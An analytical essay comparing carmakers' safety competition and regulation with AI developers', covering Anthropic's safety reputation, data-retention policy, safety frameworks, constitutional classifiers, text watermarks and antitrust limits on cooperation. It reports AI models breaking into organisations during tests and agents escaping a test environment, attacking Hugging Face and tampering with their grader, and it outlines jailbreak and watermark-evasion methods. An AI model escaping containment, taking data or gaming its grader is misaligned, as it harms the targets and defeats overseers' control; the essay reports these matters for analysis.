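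NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the proposed extension by saying that automatic emergency braking "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that carmakers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles. Truck drivers have also told regulators about systems that braked for the shadow of a bridge. Braking for no reason on a motorway can cause the kind of crash the systems are meant to prevent.

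Safety groups think the delay is needless. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which found it odd that the same department was hurrying driverless cars onto the road, since they also depend on automatic braking. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, had already told Carrier Management (2024) that even the 2029 deadline was later than necessary.

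The EU acted earlier, requiring AEB on new models from July 2022 and on every new car from July 2024. The requirement for AEB to detect pedestrians and cyclists takes effect two years later in each case.

### Did early adopters make the laws possible?

There is a good case that carmakers that adopted safety equipment early helped bring about the laws that later required it. American law allows NHTSA to issue a standard only if it is practicable, meets a need for safety and sets objective terms, and a car already on sale with a feature is strong evidence that the feature is practicable. Early adoption also gives regulators crashes to study. NHTSA required electronic stability control after studies had shown large benefits, and shelved a rule on anti-lock brakes when it could not show a net benefit. Bohlin traced the Swedish belt rules of 1966 largely to ideas that Volvo had held since 1959.

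Rules that required more than carmakers were already selling have been hard to put into effect. The government proposed requiring airbags in 1969, when no carmaker sold them, and the requirement did not take effect until the 1990s. The 2024 AEB rule requires performance that many current systems cannot deliver reliably, and it is now heading for delay too. The IIHS awards got pedestrian detection into most new cars without a law, so the weak promise carmakers had to meet was not the only influence on them, though it may have given them little reason to build better systems.

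Rivals may instead have moved only when a law was close. Swedish carmakers other than Volvo mostly kept the diagonal belt until the mid-1960s, shortly before the rules excluded it from the front seats. Chrysler chose airbags when it had to install some kind of automatic protection. The automatic braking pledge may also have been a way to avoid a law. NHTSA had asked for comments on the technology in January 2015, and ten of the companies signed up after the consumer groups had filed their petition. The other ten had committed months earlier, though, so the petition cannot be the whole reason for the agreement.

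The AEB figures suggest that each account fits different companies. Toyota and Nissan put the system in most of their cars at least four years before the deadline, which the deadline alone would not explain. General Motors had AEB on almost every car and small pickup but left it off nearly all its heavier vehicles while their deadline was two years away. Competition and ratings seem able to bring a feature to half or more of new cars. The evidence from belts, airbags and AEB suggests that reaching the rest takes a deadline that somebody checks, whether it is set by law or by a public promise.

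### Volvo and lidar

Volvo has kept up in some respects. It was among the first four companies to meet the AEB target, 60 years after it introduced its belt. But an early adopter can misjudge the next device. In 1981, a few months after Mercedes-Benz delivered its first cars with airbags, Bohlin wrote that neither airbags nor automatic belts were expected to sell widely.

Volvo has recently had trouble with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with pulses of laser light and works in the dark. In September 2022, Volvo announced in *Through the eyes of a Volvo car* that its electric EX90 would have one in the roofline. Before any customer had the car, Volvo forecast from its own research that lidar could reduce accidents with severe outcomes by up to 20 per cent and improve overall crash avoidance by up to 9 per cent.

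The lidar sensor was at first standard on the EX90 and the ES90 saloon. In autumn 2025 Volvo made it optional for the 2026 models, and within weeks dropped it altogether (Ismail, 2025, *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models*). Volvo said its supplier, Luminar, had failed to meet its contract, but Luminar threatened to sue before it went bankrupt.

By July 2026 Volvo had also given up on the functions it had planned for cars already on the road. Lautier reports in *Volvo éteint définitivement le lidar de ses EX90* that the lidar on those cars had only ever collected data, so owners lost a benefit they had been promised but had never used. Volvo is paying Norwegian owners 18,000 kroner each, about $1,900, and has offered Americans service vouchers worth around $1,500.

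Volvo did worse with lidar than with the belt, but the comparison is not damning. The belt protected people from the day they bought the car, and Volvo's engineers had designed it themselves. Lidar depended on software that never arrived and on Luminar, a small supplier whose biggest customer was Volvo, according to InsideEVs. Bosch could spread the cost of anti-lock brakes over many carmakers, but Luminar could not do the same with lidar when Volvo left. Volvo maintains that both models are very safe without the sensor, and the EX90 still has eight cameras, five radars and 16 ultrasonic sensors. Nobody outside the company can check the 20 per cent claim now, because no Volvo ever used lidar to avoid a crash.

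## Does a reputation for safety pay an AI developer, and do its rivals follow?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sells itself on safety more than any other AI developer. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. In *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a WIRED article of December 2025, she compared Anthropic's reports on its models' limits to a carmaker's crash-test studies. She argued that a film of a dummy flying through a windscreen is alarming, but that buyers may be readier to buy the car if they learn that its maker then improved it.

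"No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she told WIRED. She also argued that Anthropic's products set something like "minimum safety standards", because companies that get used to a reliable model will expect the same of others. If she is right, safety attracts customers and also pushes rivals to make their products safer.

One weakness in her comparison is that Anthropic writes the reports on its own models, while car buyers trust crash tests largely because the IIHS or a government agency runs them on every maker's cars to the same standard. Anthropic's reports are more like Volvo's study of 28,000 accidents, which was informative but came from the company that sold the seat belt.

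### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the cost of building safely the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where many of them write, defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system, one that does what people intend, compared with an unaligned one. The cost may be money, developers' time, computing power or lost performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version. At the other extreme, aligning the system removes all of its performance, and the developer has nothing to sell.

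EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two ways of dealing with this cost. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them agree to do so, and the other is to find methods that reduce it. Both happened in the car industry, where mandates made every firm pay for airbags and orders from many firms lowered the price of parts.

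Some of the burden of safety falls on customers. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the safeguards that stop attackers can also stop researchers and people who defend computer networks. Anthropic lets such users prove who they are, but the review can take days or weeks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also told investors in its IPO prospectus that its precautions might let rivals with looser rules improve their models faster.

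### What the sales figures can show

Kahn (2025), in the Fortune profile *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, credited the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. Anthropic's sales have grown rapidly since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus, puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Yeni Şafak gives the growth rates, from which revenue in the two earlier quarters can be calculated.

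| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the quarter before | Safety-related events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | not given | Dispute with the Pentagon begins; Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
| April to June | 11.6 | 145% | Anthropic announces that it will keep customers' data for 30 days |
| July to September | 16.8 | 45% | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations |

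Anthropic took in $16.3 billion over the first two quarters of 2026, matching the half-year total in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It took in $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025.

Anthropic's revenue rose nearly fourteenfold in a year, and a reputation for safety cannot account for much of that. The company had presented itself as the careful developer since 2021, so its reputation was about as strong before the rise as during it. Its models and the market for AI that writes software had both changed a great deal. inSüdthüringen's *KI-Firma Anthropic plant Börsengang mit Billionen-Bewertung* attributes Claude's strength with business customers both to its programming tools and to Anthropic's focus on controllable systems that keep a firm within the law.

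More than 80 per cent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. This suggests that customers want the newest and most capable model, although a customer who trusted Anthropic above all would upgrade too. On Vercel, a platform through which developers reach many different models, free-to-download "open" models processed more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers were clearly paying far more for each piece of work they gave Claude. They may have been paying for trust, but open models were also about four months behind in performance, and developers have good reason to keep hard jobs for the better model. The premium is also under pressure. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September.

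Nobody seems to have done an AI version of the Texas study of car safety awards, comparing the sales of equally capable models from developers with different reputations. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter mostly to capability, saying that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also names the safety rule on keeping data as a cause.

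### The Pentagon and the break-ins

Two episodes in 2026 tested how customers would react to news about Anthropic's safety. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, because Anthropic would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

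Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, whatever the courts decide. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so any such losses were small by comparison. Some customers may even have liked the refusal, but the revenue totals don't distinguish them from the many who wanted a better programming tool.

The second episode hurt Anthropic's reputation for safety. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to be isolated, but they had access to the open internet, and they exploited weaknesses in company networks and took data. According to inSüdthüringen, critics took this as proof that even a firm with a strong safety promise struggles to control very autonomous AI. Growth slowed sharply in the same quarter, though the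 unpopular models, the stronger competition and the data rule would each have slowed it even without the break-ins.

Carmakers in the 1950s feared that any talk of crashes would drive buyers away. Fortune (2026) draws a similar lesson for Dario Amodei from the airlines, whose advertisements long avoided mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am did advertise its security in the 1980s, until a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told the magazine that the whole industry then stopped using the word "safe".

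Amodei has talked about danger far more bluntly than any airline. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, yet Anthropic's sales have multiplied. A nervous passenger can avoid a crash by choosing another airline, but a company that leaves Anthropic for a rival is no safer from a catastrophe that would reach everyone. That is probably why the warning hasn't driven customers away. For the same reason, they have little to gain from paying Anthropic extra to prevent a catastrophe.

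### The rule about customers' data

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep customers' prompts to its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, and the models' answers for 30 days. Many business customers were used to "zero data retention", under which the developer stores nothing. Anthropic wanted the records to spot new kinds of cyberattack. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some attackers use login details stolen from legitimate customers, and that the company can hardly detect them without watching the traffic.

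Account holders got some of the benefit, since nobody wants thieves using their account, but most of it went to the people whom attackers would otherwise have hit. In a passage that Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic conceded that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

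Competitors did not adopt Anthropic's data retention rule. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models, and it is testing a system that would hide their data from OpenAI even while its computers process it. Customers complained about Anthropic's rule on social media. On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement and said eligible customers could use Fable with no retention until the new system was ready. An early version arrived on 23 November, so neither safeguard covered those customers for about 12 weeks.

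Under the new system, the records are still kept for 30 days, but in the customer's cloud storage, and the customer holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs, scans the records from time to time for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with the relevant transcripts and decides what to do. Anthropic learns only that there was an alert. It expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" for customers.

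In Christiano's terms, Anthropic failed to get its rivals to pay the tax and then found a way to reduce it. More than 100 customers helped design the system. It probably protects a bank against thieves with stolen passwords about as well as the original rule did, but it looks weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the customer would receive the transcripts and Anthropic would not.

### Frameworks, and the promise to pause

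Rivals have been much quicker to follow Anthropic in publishing safety policies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, set out which dangerous abilities it would test its models for and what safeguards it would need at each stage. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and about a dozen had done so by the end of 2025. Since January 2026 a Californian law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. That requirement came a little over two years after Anthropic's policy, whereas the three-point belt took ten years to become compulsory in Sweden.

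The speed at which other AI developers adopted safety frameworks makes the comparison with carmakers look more favourable than it is. Governments organised the summits and asked for the policies, so Anthropic's example was only one influence. A framework is also just a document, in which each company chooses its own thresholds. It resembles the carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic braking, except that cars had to pass a common test and the frameworks have no equivalent.

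In February 2026, Anthropic removed the most demanding part of its policy, a promise to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. It reasoned that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. The change moved Anthropic closer to its competitors. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

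A Volvo owner's belt worked just as well when Saab left belts out, and Volvo risked only the cost of the belts and perhaps a few sales. Anthropic, by contrast, believes that a rival's careless system could harm everybody, including Anthropic's customers, so its own caution protects nobody unless others are cautious too or it stays ahead of them. The argument is coherent, but a company could use it to excuse almost any decision to press on, because if it must lead in order to be safe, it can drop any safeguard that threatens its lead.

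In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow development. Anthropic committed, whatever others did, to hosting embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who would work inside the company and examine its models. Within days Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, the clearest case of a rival directly following Anthropic. However, hosting evaluators costs little until they find something that ought to delay a profitable model. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

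### Is the safety talk marketing?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published a statement against the company. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, criticises Anthropic because it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* names the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow among the signatories, and reports a further charge that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded the rival developer xAI, but the group also included people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down.

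In June, Thompson had made a subtler criticism in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), arguing that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. He does not call Anthropic insincere. On this view, even sincere people can do this, because those who are sure that they are the safe developer will see their own growth as good for the world.

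Dario Amodei answered another critic, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, at length. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, gives both men's lists. Amodei's consists of decisions that cost Anthropic something, among them the following:

- it backed SB 53
- it filtered biological requests very strictly
- it delayed the release of Mythos
- it refused the Pentagon's terms
- it does not sell to companies based in China

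Calvin's includes the dropped promise to pause, Anthropic's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a letter to Congress attributing the break-ins to a misconfigured test rather than the models' goals. Anthropic later backed away from that letter.

Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several of them. Even so, a firm that cared only about its image could have found cheaper ways to improve it than losing the federal government as a customer, so the charge that safety is only marketing seems wrong. There is better evidence, from both the data rule and the promise to pause, that Anthropic gives way on safety when it would otherwise fall behind OpenAI.

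The pressure on Anthropic comes from customers, who can leave, and from its own belief that it has to stay at the front of the field, rather than from shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its investors' returns against "the long-term benefit of humanity". The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and an independent trust elects most of the directors, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors knew all this and still paid $81.3 billion for shares in the flotation, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

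Anthropic has since slowed down slightly on its own. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (December 2026, in Russian), the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building its next flagship model, by six weeks to January 2027. It moved more than 100 specialists to security work and repaired over 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. It will also wait 14 days after training a model before using that model to speed up further development.

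For a rough estimate of this tax, suppose the delay pushes all of Anthropic's later growth back by six weeks. At the third quarter's growth rate of 45 per cent in 13 weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay, since 1.45^(6/13) is about 1.19. The company would need 19 per cent more sales to make up for it, a bigger gain than the 11 per cent that a safety award brought a car in Texas. This is an upper limit, because existing models will keep selling and some of the repairs were overdue anyway.

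Amodei has asked the American government to require independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI models. Both requirements would apply to every developer, and the pause would be at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has set itself.

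## Are shared AI safety methods like the shared seat belt?

Anthropic's rivals did not copy its rule on keeping customers' data, but AI developers have often used safety methods that a competitor published. Like Volvo's belt, these methods cost one firm money to develop and are then free for others to use. The comparison fits some methods better than others, because they differ in who benefits and how much they cost to run.

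### What developers have shared

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system from human judgments. People watched two short clips of the system's behavior and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers trained the system to score highly on that model's predictions. OpenAI applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but had not had the training. ChatGPT came out of this work, and other developers adopted similar training.

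Later in 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, which replaces some of the human judgments with a list of written principles. The model uses those principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and an AI system does much of the comparing of answers.

| Method | Shared by | Terms | Known users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind | Research paper | Most makers of chatbots |
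| Constitutional AI (2022) | Anthropic | Research paper | DeepSeek |
| Llama Guard (2023), a filter for harmful text | Meta | Free download; the largest firms need Meta's permission | Firms that build on open models |
| Inspect (2024), a testing toolkit | UK AI Security Institute | Open-source code | Anthropic, among others |
| SynthID for text (2024), a watermark | Google DeepMind | Open-source code | Anthropic |
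| Petri (2025), an automated audit of a model's behavior | Anthropic | Open-source code | UK AI Security Institute |
| Automated alignment researchers (2026) | Anthropic | Research paper, code and tests | None known |
| Warnings about threats and weaknesses (from 2025) | Frontier Model Forum | Members only | Six member firms |

Meta's licence for the first version of its Llama Guard filter required firms with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so almost everyone except Meta's biggest rivals could use it freely. Google and OpenAI have since released downloadable filters of their own.

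The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, has the most restrictive terms. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information voluntarily. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers dangerous capabilities, threats, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers outside the Forum get none of this information. Armbruster's *Frontier Model Forum*, a business website's summary of press reports, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began to use the Forum to catch Chinese firms copying their models. That protects the members' revenue, so they had reason to cooperate whether or not it made anyone safer.

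### Watermarks spread when a law required them

Anthropic's use of Google's SynthID watermark is the clearest case of a developer adopting a rival's free safety method. Claude models released since 2 August 2026 mark their text with a version of SynthID, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several plausible choices for the next. The watermark slightly biases those choices, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers can't see but a detector can find.

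Google's watermarking code had been available since 2024, but the EU AI Act's transparency rules, which require developers to mark AI-generated content, only began to apply in August 2026. Anthropic gives those rules as its reason for watermarking in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic to add text watermarks to future Claude models* that the company marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a reliable way to limit the watermark to one region.

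In 2024 OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) cites a company survey in which almost 30 per cent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a watermark that is on by default only in the EU. It uses OpenAI's own method, textGrain, which the company says works at least as well as SynthID. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、テキスト用の電子透かし「textGrain」を導入 ChatGPTとCodexはEUから* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to release the code.

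The obstacle to watermarking ChatGPT's text was that the benefit goes to readers, teachers and publishers, while the person who pays for ChatGPT may prefer that nobody can tell the text came from it. In this respect a watermark is more like a car's smog controls than its seat belts. Neither price nor quality explains the delay. OpenAI's tests on eight benchmarks found no real difference in its best model with and without the watermark.

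Adoption was faster for images and audio. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Both steps came shortly before the legal duty to mark AI content took effect, so they are weak evidence that a free method spreads without a law. But OpenAI chose a competitor's system over its own for both.

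### What a safety classifier costs to run

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic developed to guard against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote rules that separate permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, from forbidden ones, such as buying restricted chemicals, and used a language model to generate training examples from those rules.

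Anthropic invited 405 people to break an early version of its jailbreak defence, offering prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version blocked over 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without it. It needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic.

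A car owner pays for a belt once, but a classifier adds to the cost of every answer. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay another $237 million. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, acknowledge that the costs limited how widely Anthropic could use the first system. They reduced them in stages:

1. A simple detector called a probe checks every exchange. It reuses calculations that the main model has already made while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing.
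2. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier examines it as well. This happened with about 5.5 per cent of real traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores and decides whether to block the answer.

According to the paper, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a mid-sized Google model, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. The table gives the paper's results, except for the added computation column, which I estimated by applying the paper's relative figures to the 23.7 per cent reported in 2025.

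| System | Computing power (first system = 100) | Added cost of running the model (%) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 100 | 23.7 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 36 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 6.6 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

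Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 per cent to compute. The saving is large enough that the exact figure hardly matters. The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent, but the rebuilt first system's rate was only 0.073 per cent, so most of the fall came from something other than the new design. The final system's rate of weaknesses is based on just one, found in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, testers would have expected to find three or four, but they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance.

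If Volvo waived a royalty, it probably saved its rivals about a dollar on $20 worth of belts. Anthropic's second paper shows rivals how to avoid some 96 per cent of a classifier's running cost, which is worth far more to them. They still have to train their own classifiers, because the papers explain the method but don't include a trained classifier. It is also hard to say whether anyone has copied the method, because OpenAI was already following a first check that uses little compute with a second that uses more in 2025, before Anthropic published its two-stage design.

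### Can a rival fit the method to its own model?

Volvo's belt needed anchor points in the car's body, but otherwise a supplier could make it for any car. A text watermark is similar, since it acts when the model picks its next token and doesn't require retraining. The first constitutional classifiers were also similar because they ran beside the main model.

The cheaper system has less of that independence because its probe reads the internal calculations of one particular model. Each model therefore needs its own probe, which only someone with access to the model's internals can build. Anthropic cut the safeguard's cost partly through this design, which also makes it harder for one firm to sell to another.

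A seat belt is one part of a car, but human feedback and constitutional AI change the whole model, and each developer has to collect its own judgments and decide what a good answer is. The methods spread anyway because they also improved the product. People preferred the smaller model in OpenAI's comparison because it followed their instructions, which is what customers pay for. DeepSeek likewise reported that constitutional AI raised DeepSeek-V3's scores when judges rated the quality of its answers. The spread of these methods is therefore weak evidence about whether developers would adopt one that only made their models safer.

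Anthropic's newest shared method uses AI agents to look for ways to fix a model's faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave a small open model with a known fault to teams of five agents run by Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several public tests. It then tried again, for up to two days. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability, and one of the safety tests stayed hidden from the agents.

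The agents worked on ten faults, and on all ten the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method did better than the best human one. But the people had at most eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. If this works outside the laboratory, a developer could share its method for finding fixes, and each rival could use it to produce a fix that suits its own model.

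Most of the ten faults harm the customer. Customers don't want a model that invents facts, flatters them, hides its uncertainty or obeys instructions that a stranger has planted in a document. A developer that removes these faults has a better product to sell, as Volvo did when it fitted belts. Models that comply with jailbreaks or tend to seek power mainly endanger other people, so fixing those faults does less to attract customers.

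### Can outsiders check that it works?

Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it. Similarly, a researcher can test an AI model with shared tools such as Inspect or Petri and publish the result. Chen and colleagues used models that other organisations had released and public tests, so outsiders can repeat the work if they pay for the agents.

Classifiers are harder to check. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have attacked versions of Anthropic's system, but only Anthropic can see how many ordinary requests it refuses. A good classifier can also fail because of how the developer connects it. When Anthropic invited people to break an early version, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a flaw in the system, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had detected harmful text. Volvo's engineers had a similar problem when owners moved the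 buckles on their belts.

Developers restrict access to the tools that detect text watermarks. OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and schools. One reason for the restrictions is that editing can hide a watermark. In OpenAI's tests, the detector found about 92 per cent of watermarked passages of 400 tokens, but only 17 per cent after someone had replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms.

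Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by a watermarked model, and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 920 of the 1,000, along with 90 essays by innocent students, or about one in 11 of all those flagged. If the cheats swap a quarter of their words, it flags only 170 of their essays and the same 90 by innocent students, which are now more than a third of those flagged.

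### Why developers hold methods back

Publishing the design of a seat belt doesn't make crashes worse, but publishing the details of a safety classifier can help people defeat it. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for that reason. Attackers also adapt, and they got past the first system by scattering a forbidden question through a piece of computer code or by having the model answer in riddles. A belt designed in 1959 still works in today's crashes, but a classifier has to be updated continually, so a rival that copies the published version gets one that is already becoming outdated.

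Developers also withhold methods because they compete. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had trained the model, citing both safety and competition. An outsider can't easily tell which reason matters more in a given case, and a firm that wants to protect a commercial secret has an incentive to cite safety.

### What antitrust law allows

A developer that publishes a method for everyone makes no agreement with its rivals, so it runs little risk under antitrust law, the law against restraining competition. Private exchanges need more care. In 2014 the American antitrust authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern, as long as firms did not share prices, costs or plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that statement a useful model for warnings about AI, but says it doesn't settle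 whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or on release dates.

The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The commentator also points out that firms that help set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

An agreement to slow down is the hardest case. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output, and that the American law protecting joint research covers it only in part. So when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both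 new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver.

I think both sides have a point because they are discussing different things. Warning a rival about a new jailbreak probably needs no exemption, but agreeing to delay model releases might. Even so, a company's lawyers may advise against a lawful exchange if the limits are unclear. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports a bill to remove that doubt. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems and data theft by Chinese companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI,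 Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the proposal's supporters had it added to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December.

Carmakers have shown why the authorities are wary. Besides the American smog case, Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for an agreement on cleaning exhaust gases. They had cooperated on the technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. According to Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official whose view Clubic reports, AI developers could face a similar charge if they agreed not to use a safety measure. Under this reasoning, firms run little legal risk by sharing a safeguard or competing to use it first, unless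 they also agree to limit how much they use it.

### How far the comparison holds

The seat belt comparison holds up better than one might expect on sharing. Nobody has found the terms on which Volvo opened its patent, but Google's watermark code is public and Anthropic says it uses that code. The classifier papers also cut most of the cost that remains once the method is free, which a free patent could not do. And if agents can cheaply repair the faults that annoy customers, developers will have a selfish reason to use them, just as drivers have a selfish reason to wear a belt.

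The seat belt comparison fits less well for the dangers that worry people most. A seat belt protects its buyer whatever other drivers do, and engineers can reproduce the crashes it guards against as often as they like. Watermarks and weapons filters mainly protect other people, and text watermarks became common only when a law required them. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure and set aside problems such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors.

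In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the program grading them. No user had tricked them into it, so a jailbreak filter was the wrong tool. Exploiting a test instead of doing the task is one of the ten faults that the automated researchers reduced, but nobody has shown that the researchers' methods would have stopped agents this capable.
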